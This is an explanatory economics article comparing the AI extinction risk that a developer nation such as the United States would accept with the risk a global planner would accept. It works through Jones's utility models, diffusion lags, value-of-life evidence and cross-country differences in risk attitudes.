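# How much AI catastrophe risk a leading nation would accept, compared with what would be best for the world

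## Who decides the risk, who bears it and who gains

Artificial intelligence (AI) may raise incomes and improve health faster than any earlier technology, but many of the researchers who build it think it could also kill everyone. Only a few countries have companies that can build the most advanced systems. The government of such a country can therefore make a decision for the whole world by allowing or stopping a dangerous development. How much risk would it accept if it considered only its own citizens, and how does that compare with the level that would be best for everyone?

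In the simplest case, a company is about to build a system that will, if it works as planned, double what every citizen can afford to consume. But there is a 5% chance that it will kill everyone on Earth. No other country would build it if this one refused. The government must decide whether to allow it.

The United States is closer to that position than it was a year ago. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued Executive Order 14409, under which the government asks companies for up to 30 days to assess frontier models (the most capable ones) before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. Companies take part voluntarily, and officials gain no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). By July the administration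 had gone further and was dictating which companies could use new models from the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. In October, Conner (2026) described the arrangement in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* as a de facto licensing system, under a framework that the administration had not made public.

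In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the same government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the speed of automated AI development. They wrote that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

### The terms of the comparison

A developer nation is a country whose firms or government build the most advanced AI and whose government could restrain that work. The United States fits this best, and China is the other main candidate. Most other countries mainly use AI built by foreign companies. Catastrophe risk is the probability that AI development ends in mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control.

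The national limit is the highest catastrophe risk that a developer nation would accept, counting only its own citizens' gains and losses. To judge whether that limit is too high or too low, economists usually compare it with the choice of a global planner, an imagined decision-maker who counts the welfare of every living person in every country. The global limit is the highest catastrophe risk that this planner would accept for the same technology. Neither limit includes the welfare of people not yet born.

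The people with power over AI are often not the people most exposed to its risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study that surveyed 272 experts over several rounds. For most risks, the experts assigned primary responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, but named other groups as most vulnerable. This is a reason to suspect that the national and global limits on risk differ, but it does not establish which is higher or by how much.

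### Weighing a gain against a chance of death

Economists usually compare gambles by expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is to the person who lives it. To find the expected utility of a gamble, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, applied this to extinction. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, sets the utility of being dead at zero, so that only the branch in which people survive contributes anything. If δ is the catastrophe risk, the gamble is worth taking as long as

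(1 − δ) × (utility with AI) is greater than (utility without AI).

How much risk is acceptable also depends on two other quantities. One is risk aversion, γ (gamma), which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When γ is above 1, utility cannot rise past a fixed limit, however much consumption grows. The higher γ is, the less risk is worth taking for the sake of growth.

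The other quantity is how much people value staying alive, which governments measure with the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. US agencies use figures of about that size or more. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) uses the same arithmetic to calculate that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, more than a year's GDP per person. The method suits small risks. For a 10% risk, it would give a value of $1 million per person, which few people could pay, so calculations about extinction use utility instead.

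The utility calculation uses the same evidence in the form of the value of a year of life, which is what a year of life is worth to a person, measured in years of that person's consumption. Jones divides the $10 million figure for a 40-year-old by the 40 years they have left, which makes a year worth about $250,000. That is roughly 6 times annual consumption per person, which is about $40,000.

Let current American consumption equal 1, and choose the units of utility so that an average American's life now scores 6. Suppose consumption doubles once and stays there, and nothing else changes. Jones's utility function then gives the following answer to the decision described above.

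| Risk aversion (γ) | Utility now | Utility after doubling | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6.69 | 10.4% |
| 2 | 6 | 6.50 | 7.7% |
| 3 | 6 | 6.38 | 5.9% |

In the middle row, 6 divided by 6.5 is 0.923, so the person breaks even at a 92.3% chance of survival, or a 7.7% risk. A 5% risk is below the break-even level in every row, though only just in the last.

These percentages are sensitive to the assumptions behind them. In his 2025 paper, Jones puts consumption per person at $56,000, which lowers the value of a year of life to about 4.5 and raises the middle figure from 7.7% to about 10%. The method also treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same odds either way. Jones notes that many people feel that the two differ, and that this instinct could lead to lower limits.

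### Why population size creates no gap

The United States has about 4% of the world's people. A 1% chance of extinction means about 82 million expected deaths, about 3.4 million of them American. A government that counts only Americans therefore ignores 96% of the expected deaths. Those deaths are an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people the decision-maker does not count. Externalities commonly lead to too much of a harmful activity, as when a factory owner ignores the smoke that drifts over a neighbouring town. So it seems that an American government would accept far too much risk, perhaps 25 times too much.

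It does not follow, because the same government also leaves out 96% of the gains. The factory's neighbours breathe the smoke and get none of the profit. If AI doubled consumption in every country, the neighbours would get the profit too. Take the middle row of the table. For 340 million Americans, the break-even condition is

340 million × (1 − δ) × 6.5 = 340 million × 6.

The planner instead counts 8.2 billion people on both sides. Population cancels in each case, so both reach a limit of 7.7%, as would the government of Luxembourg. This property is built into Jones's model. Population appears in his formula for social welfare but doesn't affect the choice, because everyone gains from growth and everyone dies if the world ends.

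The cancellation depends on the assumption that the catastrophe strikes everyone alike. Under that assumption, the national and global limits can still differ if gains are smaller or come later abroad, or if starting incomes or attitudes to risk differ.

Unequal gains are the most obvious route to excessive risk. Diffusion is the spread of a technology and its gains from the country that developed it to others, and the diffusion lag is the number of years by which another country receives those gains later than the developer nation. If diffusion is slow or incomplete, foreigners carry the full risk of death for a fraction of the reward, and the planner's limit falls below the nation's. The extreme case appears in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of two players racing for a prize. (The prize is the advantage a country or firm gets from reaching advanced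 AI before its rival.) When the winner takes everything, the leader should deploy once the prize exceeds

(I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where I is the cost of investment, π the chance that deployment goes safely and D the loss that ruin inflicts on each player. The planner has 2D in place of D, because both players are ruined together. With a 90% chance of safety, a loss of 100 and no investment cost, the leader goes ahead for a prize of 11 and the planner holds out for 22.

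The paper calls this an aggregation effect, and it looks like the population argument in mathematical form. However, it depends on the loser getting nothing. If the follower gains as much as the leader and there is no investment cost, the planner's threshold falls back to 11. Benefit sharing, a commitment by a developer nation or firm to give other countries AI access, computing power or money, would therefore bring the two limits closer together if the commitment were kept.

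Differences in starting income can have the opposite effect. In Jones's model, the value of a year of life rises with consumption, so poorer people are more willing to gamble for much higher living standards. With γ at 2, an average American would accept a 7.7% risk to double their consumption, while a person who consumes half as much would accept 16.7%. Developer nations are richer than most of the world, so on income alone they might accept less risk than the global planner would.

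That conclusion needs caution because the formula is unreliable at low incomes. With γ at 2, it implies that a life on less than about $5,700 a year is worse than death, an absurd description of how poor people regard their lives. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size for the poorest countries is unknown.

A nation can accept more or less risk than the rest of the world would because their attitudes to risk differ. If risk aversion, γ, were 1 in the developer nation and 3 everywhere else, the nation would accept a 10.4% risk of catastrophe in exchange for doubling consumption, while people abroad with the same income would accept only 5.9%. If the values were swapped, the nation would be the more cautious one. A government may also be more or less cautious than its own citizens, in which case it would take a different risk from the one they would choose.

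### Choosing a risk and paying for safety

Much of the confusion about population size comes from treating two government decisions as one. The first is how much catastrophe risk to accept in return for AI's gains, and the second is how much money to spend on making AI safer. Jones (2023) studies the first decision, while Jones (2025) assumes that AI will be developed and studies the second.

The population argument is sound for spending. Suppose a safety programme costs the United States $10 billion and brings the world $100 billion in benefits, spread evenly across its people. Americans pay the full cost and receive about $4 billion of the benefit. A government that counts only Americans would reject the programme, while the planner would approve it. Nothing cancels here, because one country pays for protection that everyone shares.

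Economists call this kind of benefit a public good because nobody can be shut out of it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues explain in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that each country or company can enjoy the protection others pay for, so each has a reason to invest less, and total investment ends up too low.

They also describe an exception, which the economist Mancur Olson called a "privileged group". An actor with enough at stake may provide a public good for its own benefit, whether or not anyone else contributes. If the programme in the example were worth $400 billion to the world, the American share would be about $16 billion, and the government would pay for it for the sake of Americans alone. At $100,000 per citizen for each percentage point of risk, a large country has a lot at stake. Blomquist and colleagues add that great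 powers acting separately may still feed a race with one another, which would undo some of the benefit.

Holding a system back for a year of testing mainly means losing a year of its gains, and that loss falls on foreigners as well as citizens. Delay is therefore different from a safety expense, though the two are easy to confuse. If the gains are equal everywhere, population cancels out of the decision about delay, as it does in the choice of risk.

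### How large the risk might be

A limit on risk is useful in practice only alongside an estimate of the actual risk, and the estimates vary widely. The largest set comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). 1,321 researchers estimated the risk of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

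More recent individual estimates tend to be higher than that median. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support such numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gives 10% to 20% but says that anybody who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", according to Scribner (2026) in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. These estimates and the survey median also measure different things, because the survey question set no deadline and included outcomes in which people survive but are disempowered.

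The survey's median lies below every limit in the table above and its mean lies above all of them, so the disagreement is wide enough to reverse the decision.

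## Jones's model of how much extinction risk is worth taking for growth

The earlier example was a one-time offer to double consumption. Jones also asked how long people should keep running a dangerous AI if each year of use makes them richer but might kill them. He circulated the model in 2023, and *American Economic Review: Insights* published it as *The AI Dilemma* in 2024.

### When to switch the AI off

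Suppose people can run an advanced AI for T years and then shut it down for good. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year there is a chance δ that it kills everyone. After T years,

consumption is c = c₀ × e^(gT), and the chance that people are still alive is e^(−δT),

where c₀ is consumption today and e, about 2.718, is the constant for continuous growth. To keep things simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. People face the danger of all T years in a single throw, and if they survive they consume c for ever.

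For N people with utility u(c), expected welfare is

e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c).

Here ρ (rho) is the discount rate, which is how quickly the weight given to future years falls. Dividing the value of one year by ρ gives the total discounted value of an endless stream of equal years.

Now consider running the AI for one year more. With probability δ everyone loses a life in which each year is worth v(c) years of consumption, so the expected loss is δ × v(c) × N/ρ. Survivors gain a fraction g of their consumption in every later year, which is worth g × N/ρ. The extra year is worth having as long as

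δ × v(c) × N/ρ is less than g × N/ρ.

Population cancels at this step, because N multiplies both the lives at risk and the extra growth. The discount rate cancels too. The AI should therefore run until

v(c) = g/δ.

With 10% growth and a 1% risk each year, people should stop taking the risk once a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. That value, v(c), starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, at a speed that depends on γ. If today's consumption is 1, then v(c) is 6 + log c when γ is 1, so it reaches 10 after a 55-fold rise in consumption. When γ is 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 after a rise of only 57%.

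| Risk aversion (γ) | Consumption at shutdown (today = 1) | Years of AI at 1% risk a year | Total risk of extinction | Years of AI at 2% risk a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% | 0 |

In the top row, a planner with γ at 1 would take a one-in-three chance of ending humanity for a 55-fold gain. The same planner would refuse to start if the yearly risk were 2%, because g/δ would then be 5 and a year of life is already worth 6. The decision changes at a yearly risk of about 1.7%. Nobody can measure the risk that precisely, and Jones describes his own two values as "completely made up".

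The table gives the best length of time to run the AI, which is shorter than the longest time people would accept. With γ at 2, running it for the best time, 4.5 years, raises expected utility by only 1.4%. Running it for ten years would carry a total extinction risk of about 9.5% and leave people no better off, in expectation, than if they had never started.

### Infinite wealth and longer lives

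A second version of the model again treats the choice as a single gamble. Adopting AI carries a one-off risk of extinction, but if humanity survives, growth is faster for ever. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The figures below are the highest risks worth taking for people alive today, if they discount the future at 1% a year.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
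|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

With γ at 2, infinite consumption is hardly worth more than 10% annual growth. Utility at consumption c is then 7 − 1/c, so an average American has a utility of 6, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. If their consumption would otherwise stay constant, they would accept a 14% risk to reach that ceiling. But ordinary growth would bring them part of the way there anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%. Jones told Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that growth of 10% a year "would be just as good as a singularity", the moment at which growth becomes infinite. With γ at 1 or below, utility has no ceiling, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain death, a result Jones finds unappealing.

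The economist Philip Trammell has objected that new products may raise the ceiling, according to a 2024 forum post by Tom Houlden that extends the model and is also titled *The AI Dilemma*. An infinitely rich person today can probably live better than one a thousand years ago, because there are more things to buy, including medicines. If AI raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, the risk worth taking would rise from one in seven to one in four. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) makes the broader objection that a goal written only in terms of consumption, utility or survival leaves out much of what would make life good after AGI.

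The value of longer life has no such ceiling. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years. With a 1% discount rate, which gives later years less weight, expected years of life rise from 50 to about 67. That gain would justify a 25% chance of death even with no extra income. This effect accounts for most of the results in the two right-hand columns.

With γ at 2, people who get both the growth and the new medical treatments would accept a 29% risk of extinction, while people who get only the growth would accept 4.9%. A nation that developed the AI and kept the treatments to itself could therefore accept about six times as much risk as countries that got only the growth.

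The highest extinction risk worth taking varies much more when the model counts people not yet born. When Jones lowers the discount rate until distant generations count almost fully, the limit for infinite consumption (γ still at 2) falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because there is more future to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 91%, because all those generations would live longer. harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, tried several ways of valuing a larger population and got limits from 8% to 52%.

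### Richer and poorer countries

Jones briefly remarks that poorer people should accept more risk, both low earners in the United States and people in the poorest countries. He doesn't develop the idea, but the stopping rule shows how richer and poorer people would disagree.

The rule sets a level of consumption at which to stop, so people in a poorer country, who start further below that level, would want to run the AI for longer. If γ is 2, growth is 10% a year everywhere and the yearly extinction risk is 1%, Americans would want to stop after 4.5 years. People who consume half as much would want to stop after 11.5 years, at a total risk of about 11%. If the yearly risk were 2%, Americans would never switch the AI on, but people in the poorer country would still want to run it for more than five years. Because there is only one AI and it threatens everyone, the two groups can't both get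 what they want. On this reasoning, an American government that followed its own citizens' wishes would be too cautious for much of the world.

That conclusion depends on γ, and some evidence on the value of life points to a much lower γ than Jones favours. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, makes this point in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2025), which responds to Jones's later paper on safety spending. He uses estimates that the value of a statistical life rises by between 0.5% and 1% when income rises by 1%. In Jones's model that percentage equals γ + 1/v, and 1/v is about 0.17, so γ should be between 0.3 and 0.8.

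Those values would change the model's results in two ways. First, the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, would never rise above 6 as people got richer, so with g/δ at 10 nobody would ever switch the AI off and extinction would eventually be certain. Second, a year of life would be worth more years of consumption to poorer people than to the rich, so poorer people should accept less risk for the same growth, which is the opposite of Jones's remark.

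The first result is hard to believe, which is a reason to doubt that such estimates, drawn from much smaller gambles, describe how people would choose between immense wealth and extinction. But the second result doesn't require extrapolating that far, since it concerns incomes that people have today. The claim that poor countries should accept more risk is weaker than it looks from the arithmetic.

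### A limit of 0.28%

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026) reaches far lower limits with a similar model. They imagine an AI that takes over all important decisions. If its goals match ours, the economy grows by 30% a year, and if they don't, everyone dies at once. Without the AI, growth is 1.75% a year. With a discount rate of 3% and a γ of 1.5, they find that a planner should go ahead only if the risk is below 0.28%. (One passage gives 0.0028%, but this is a slip; their table and summary both give 0.28%.) The limit is 45% with γ at 1 and about 0.001% with γ at 2.

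Growth of 30% should make people more willing to gamble than Jones's 10% does. The low figure comes instead from the level of consumption at which Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero. Jones chooses the scale of utility so that a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, in line with what people pay to avoid small risks. Growiec and Prettner give zero utility to a life at bare subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. With γ at 1.5, people already have 99.5% of the highest possible utility. Even infinite wealth could add only the remaining 0.5%, so people would accept little risk to get it.

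The same assumption makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. By Jones's arithmetic, the value of a statistical life would then be close to $700 million, about 70 times the figure he starts from. If a year of life is instead worth 6 years of consumption and the rest of their calculation stays the same, the limit rises from 0.28% to about 16%. With γ at 1, the same change raises the limit only from 45% to 59%. So their baseline is a poor guide to how much risk people would accept.

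Other parts of Growiec and Prettner's analysis don't depend on that number. Jones treats the risk as a single event at the start, while they also consider an AI that behaves well for decades and then cannot be corrected when its goals turn out to be wrong. At a 3% discount rate, a loss 50 years away counts for only 22% as much as an immediate one, so the planner accepts up to a 1.2% chance of a delayed disaster, compared with 0.28% for an immediate one. They also point out that a few political leaders or company heads will probably make the decision, and that such people seem unusually willing to take risks. The row with γ at 1 may therefore be a better guide to their choices.

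A more principled reason for a low limit appears in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), by the same two economists. They observe that when parents die, the children they leave behind partly make up for the loss, while extinction leaves nobody. Jones concedes that his model ignores this difference, and neither he nor they calculate how much it would lower the limit.

### What happens if the risk can change

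In the simple model, growth stops when the AI is switched off, which makes AI look better than it is because the alternative is no growth at all. Houlden lets the economy grow by 2% a year without AI and spreads the risk over the years of use. With γ just above 1, growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, the best length of time to run the AI drops from 37 years to 15. With γ at 2, it drops to zero. At a 2% discount rate, the first year of AI would add about 0.6% to the value of the future and carry a 1% risk of losing all of it.

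He also asks whether a six-month pause for safety work would help if it cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9% and AI then brought growth of 30%. The pause was worthwhile only when γ was low and either people discounted the future slowly or the work achieved the larger cut. It raised the value of the future by 3.27% in the best cases and lowered it by around 0.4% where it was not worthwhile. When he let planners choose the length of the pause, he at first found that cautious planners should not pause at all, which is odd, since they have the most to fear. In August 2025 he reported that his code had settled on the best answer nearby and missed better ones further away. The corrected results favor a pause in cases where the original had none. He left the old table in the post, so readers need the note at the top to interpret it.

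Jones's planner can always escape the danger by switching AI off. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) that this is too optimistic, because if any risky technology already exists, standing still is dangerous as well. Faster development can lower the total risk because the world spends less time at each dangerous stage, and because richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. But as they explain in an earlier version of the paper, their argument is about speeding up all technology, including the kind that protects people. A country that speeds up AI alone can't rely on it.

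Another gap is that nobody knows δ. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a technology that may be good or bad. People find out which partly by scaling it up, which is irreversible, and partly by waiting. The developer in their model may gain more from success than the rest of society does, or suffer less from failure, which is how other countries might see the United States. They prove that a cap on how far the technology may advance in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in, gives the best worst-case result whatever the developer privately knows. But the regulator in the proof cares about the whole of society, and a national government might not.

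In the newest of these models, the danger depends on safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk below about 1% and to delay progress by no more than a year so that a rival cannot catch up.

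Without extra protection, the last model in the scenario would carry 57 times the risk the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the risk almost six times. Each halving takes about three months even if the company devotes all its computing power to it, so the work would take 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research turned out to be much less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, the regulator would have to break one of the promises.

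Gan suggests doing only safety research at first and then following the usual development schedule. The late start is less of a setback than it seems because computing power keeps growing. After a year's wait, a job that would have taken half of the company's computers takes only an eighth. If safety research is just productive enough for the company to keep both promises under this plan, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service.

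Gan does not judge whether 8% is acceptable. By Jones's figures for γ = 2, 8% is too high if AI brings only growth, but well within the limit if AI also halves the death rate.

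## A worked comparison of one nation's limit with the world's

Jones's main model assumes that everyone is equally rich and gets the same growth. But a developer nation's citizens are already richer than most of the world, and they may receive AI's gains earlier or keep them for themselves. The two-country calculation below illustrates how much these differences matter by applying Jones's utility function to a one-off gamble. Its percentages are not forecasts of what any government would do.

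### Two groups of people and one gamble

The developer nation in the example resembles the United States, with 4% of the world's people. Each of its citizens consumes 1 unit a year, and everyone else consumes 0.25. The nation's companies can build an AI that will either permanently raise the citizens' consumption tenfold or immediately kill everyone on Earth. At 10% growth a year, a tenfold rise would take about 23 years. The calculation leaves out rival developers, longer lives and any growth that would happen without AI.

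These inputs are rounded from real figures. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026, and WorldAtlas' *How Many People Are In The US?* gives 341.8 million Americans in July 2025, which is 4.2% of that total. The World Bank's *ICP 2021* puts 2021 consumption per person, adjusted for local prices, at $52,654 in the United States and $12,948 worldwide. Excluding Americans, the world figure falls to about $11,300, or 0.21 of the American level, so 0.25 slightly overstates relative living standards in the rest of the world.

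Let U be the average utility today of the people whom the decision-maker counts, and let G be the average amount they gain if the AI works. Death again has a utility of zero, so at a catastrophe risk of δ going ahead is worthwhile as long as

(1 − δ) × (U + G) is greater than U.

Rearranging this gives the highest acceptable risk:

limit = G / (G + U).

G and U are averages over the developer nation's citizens for the national limit and over everyone for the global limit. If G is zero or negative, no risk is acceptable.

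With risk aversion (γ) at 1, utility is 6 + log c, where c is consumption. An American has a utility of 6 today. Multiplying consumption by 10 adds log 10, or 2.30, which raises utility to 8.30, so the national limit is 2.30 divided by 8.30, or 27.7%. A person abroad has a utility of 6 + log 0.25, or 4.61, today, and the world average is 4.67. The global limit depends on what happens abroad if the AI works.

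| Consumption abroad if the AI works | Global limit, γ = 1 | Global limit, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises tenfold at once | 33.0% | 52.8% |
| Rises tenfold after 10 years | 27.0% | 45.4% |
| Rises tenfold after 25 years | 19.6% | 34.8% |
| Rises tenfold after 50 years | 11.1% | 20.6% |
| Stays the same | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Falls by 10% | 0% | 0% |
| *National limit, for comparison* | *27.7%* | *13.0%* |

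### When the nation accepts too much risk

If the developer nation keeps all the gains, a planner with γ at 1 would accept a risk of 1.9%, while the nation would accept 27.7%, about 14 times as much. Population size cancels out when everyone gains, but it matters here because only 4% of people gain. The average gain therefore falls from 2.30 to 0.09, while everyone still faces the risk of death.

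The planner's limit drops to zero if consumption abroad falls by 10%, as it might if AI replaced the goods and services that poorer countries sell. A fall of just over 9% is enough. The planner would then reject even a perfectly safe AI, although total world consumption would more than double, because the planner counts utility instead of money and the loss falls on the 96% of people who live abroad, who have less to begin with. About a fifteenth of the American gain would cover what the others lose, so the planner objects to how the gains are shared.

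Complete exclusion is an extreme assumption because diffusion usually happens eventually. The middle rows of the table show the effect of a lag before diffusion. They use a discount rate of 3% a year, so a gain that starts 10 years from now counts for 74% of an immediate one. The two limits are equal when the lag is about 9 years. The planner would accept more risk than the nation if the lag were shorter, and less if it were longer.

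The crossing point would be about 26 years at a discount rate of 1% a year, and about 5 years at 5%. People in different countries may also discount the future at different rates. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018), which surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries, found that many of the most patient populations were in Europe and the English-speaking world. If people in poorer countries discount the future faster than Americans do, a given lag is worse for them than a single shared rate would imply. Evidence on how long such lags have been for earlier technologies, and how long they are now for AI, comes later.

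### When the nation is too cautious

In the top row of the table, the gains reach everyone at once, and the nation accepts too little risk rather than too much. The planner accepts more because people abroad start with lower utility, so they have less to lose, and they gain at least as much.

The gap is much wider with γ at 2. Utility is then 7 − 1/c, which stays below 7. An American's utility rises from 6 to 6.9, a gain of 0.9, and the national limit is 13.0%. The utility of someone abroad rises from 3 to 6.6, a gain of 3.6, and the global limit is 52.8%. The planner would accept as much risk as the nation does even if consumption abroad rose by only 13% instead of tenfold. With a lag, the planner would still accept more risk than the nation until the lag reached about 69 years.

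Suppose the risk is 20%, γ is 2 and the AI would spread quickly. An American government that followed its citizens' wishes would refuse to go ahead, even though, on this calculation, the gamble would be worth taking for most of humanity. Discussions of AI risk rarely consider that a rich country might be too careful.

However, nobody should take a global limit of 52.8% at face value. It means the planner would accept slightly worse than even odds of human survival in exchange for more consumption. The limit is this high because, with γ at 2, the formula gives an ordinary life abroad a value not far above that of death. The limit is also sensitive to small changes in the inputs. If consumption abroad is 0.21 of the American level instead of 0.25, it rises to 63.5%, while the figure for γ at 1 barely moves, from 33.0% to 33.8%.

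A single average also hides the range of incomes abroad. According to the World Bank's *New International Comparison Program data sheds light on global economy*, three in four people live in countries where average consumption is below the world mean. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, the poorest country measured, average consumption was $689 in 2021, and with γ at 2 the formula gives people there a utility far below zero. The calculation avoids this absurd result only by averaging their consumption with that of everyone else outside the United States.

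The evidence on the value of life that Danial Lashkari cites, described above, implies that γ is below 1, which would reverse the ranking. At γ = 0.5, the national limit is 41.9% and the global limit is 30.9%, even when consumption rises tenfold everywhere at once.

| Risk aversion (γ) | National limit | Global limit if everyone gains tenfold at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41.9% | 30.9% |
| 1 | 27.7% | 33.0% |
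| 2 | 13.0% | 52.8% |

So the claim that a rich nation is too cautious depends on the value of γ, which economists have not settled. The danger of unequal gains is more certain, because if nobody abroad gains, the national limit is at least 11 times the global one at every value of γ in the table.

The income effect applies much more to the United States than to China. China's GDP per person was $20,407 in 2021, close to the world average of $20,271, although China spends an unusually large share of its income on investment rather than consumption. In the example with γ at 1, a person with a quarter of American consumption would accept a 33.3% risk for a tenfold gain, and the planner would accept 33.0%. If China were the developer nation, its limit would therefore be close to the planner's, as long as its gains spread quickly.

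### Whether poorer lives count for less

Many people would object that the planner does not treat everyone equally, as it is supposed to. With γ at 1, the planner gives a year of life a utility of 4.61 abroad and 6 in the United States, so a foreigner's death counts for about 77% as much as an American's. With γ at 2, a foreigner's death counts for half as much.

Economists who use a single utility function give every person the same weight, but the function assigns more utility to a life with more consumption. The practical effect is the same as if they meant that poorer people matter less. The planner is willing to risk poorer people's lives partly because, by this measure, they have less to lose.

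To test how much depends on this, suppose that every life today has a utility of 6, whatever the person consumes. With γ at 1, a tenfold rise in consumption still adds 2.30 for everybody, and the global limit under full diffusion falls from 33.0% to 27.7%, the same as the national limit. The planner's greater appetite for risk disappears. Any diffusion lag at all then makes the planner more cautious than the nation:

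| Diffusion lag | Global limit, shared utility function | Global limit, every life worth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 27.7% |
| 10 years | 27.0% | 22.4% |
| 25 years | 19.6% | 15.9% |
| 50 years | 11.1% | 8.9% |

When γ is 2, valuing every life at 6 lowers the global limit from 52.8% to 36.8%, which is still well above the national limit of 13.0%. The gap remains because extra consumption adds four times as much utility for a person who starts with a quarter as much, and the planner counts this larger gain whether or not it values all lives equally.

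Another way to avoid the problem is to ask how much risk each person would accept for themselves, which requires no judgement about whose life is worth more. If people everywhere value a year of life at 6 years of their own consumption, they all accept the same risk for a tenfold gain (27.7% with γ at 1 and 13.0% with γ at 2), so the national and global limits are equal.

That assumption is fairly realistic. We would expect it to hold if the value of a statistical life rose in proportion to income, the top of the range that Lashkari reports. If the value rose less than in proportion to income, as in the rest of his range, poorer people would accept less risk than Americans for the same proportional gain. On that evidence, it is safer to assume that a rich nation's limit is about right for the world if gains spread at once, and too high if they do not.

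### How attitudes to risk differ between countries

All the figures so far use the same γ for everyone, but large surveys show that attitudes to risk differ between countries. Falk and colleagues asked people to choose repeatedly between a lottery and a sure payment, and to rate their own willingness to take risks. They adjusted the sums to each country's median income. Risk taking was most common in Africa and the Middle East.

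Bouchouicha and Vieider (2019), in *Growth, Entrepreneurship, and Risk-Tolerance*, used a simpler question, which asked 107,000 people in 78 countries how much they resembled a person who values adventure and taking risks. On average, people in poor countries were more tolerant of risk than people in rich ones, even after adjusting for geography, institutions and genetic differences between populations. Within each country, though, people with higher incomes were more tolerant of risk. Bouchouicha and Vieider call this combination the risk-income paradox.

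The survey question is about adventure, so it may be a weak guide to decisions about money, and weaker still for extinction. In a test of the question in a district of Karnataka, India, about 450 people chose between a sure sum and an even chance of winning 450 rupees. People who scored higher on the question wanted a larger sure sum to give up the bet, but only about 8 rupees more for each point on its six-point scale. Country averages matched better, with a correlation of about 0.5 across 23 countries between the survey answers and students' ratings of their own willingness to take risks.

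Paid experiments support the finding. Vieider, Chmura and Martinsson, in *Risk attitudes, development, and growth*, tested about 3,000 people in 30 countries and found a strong negative correlation between a country's tolerance of risk and its income per person. l'Haridon and Vieider (2019), in *All over the map*, found the same pattern in detailed measurements from 30 countries. Because Vieider worked on all three studies, they are not entirely independent.

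The broadest evidence comes from *The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences* (Becker, Borner and colleagues, 2026), which combines the existing surveys into one dataset. According to *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, a summary of that work, the dataset covers 116 countries, and average willingness to take risks is often lower in more developed countries. Becker and colleagues report that the ranking of countries is fairly stable across representative surveys, but that results differ systematically with the method of measurement.

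Economists have offered several explanations for why rich countries are cautious. One is that risk-tolerant people had more children when societies were poor and have fewer now that raising children is expensive. Bouchouicha and Vieider found some support for this in data on family size. They found only weak evidence for the alternative, that parents teach children to take risks where entrepreneurs earn much more than employees. People are also more willing to take risks in countries with more unequal incomes, according to *Inequality and Risk Preference* (Dohmen and van Landeghem, 2024). The United States is more unequal than most rich countries, so its people may be less cautious than their average income would suggest.

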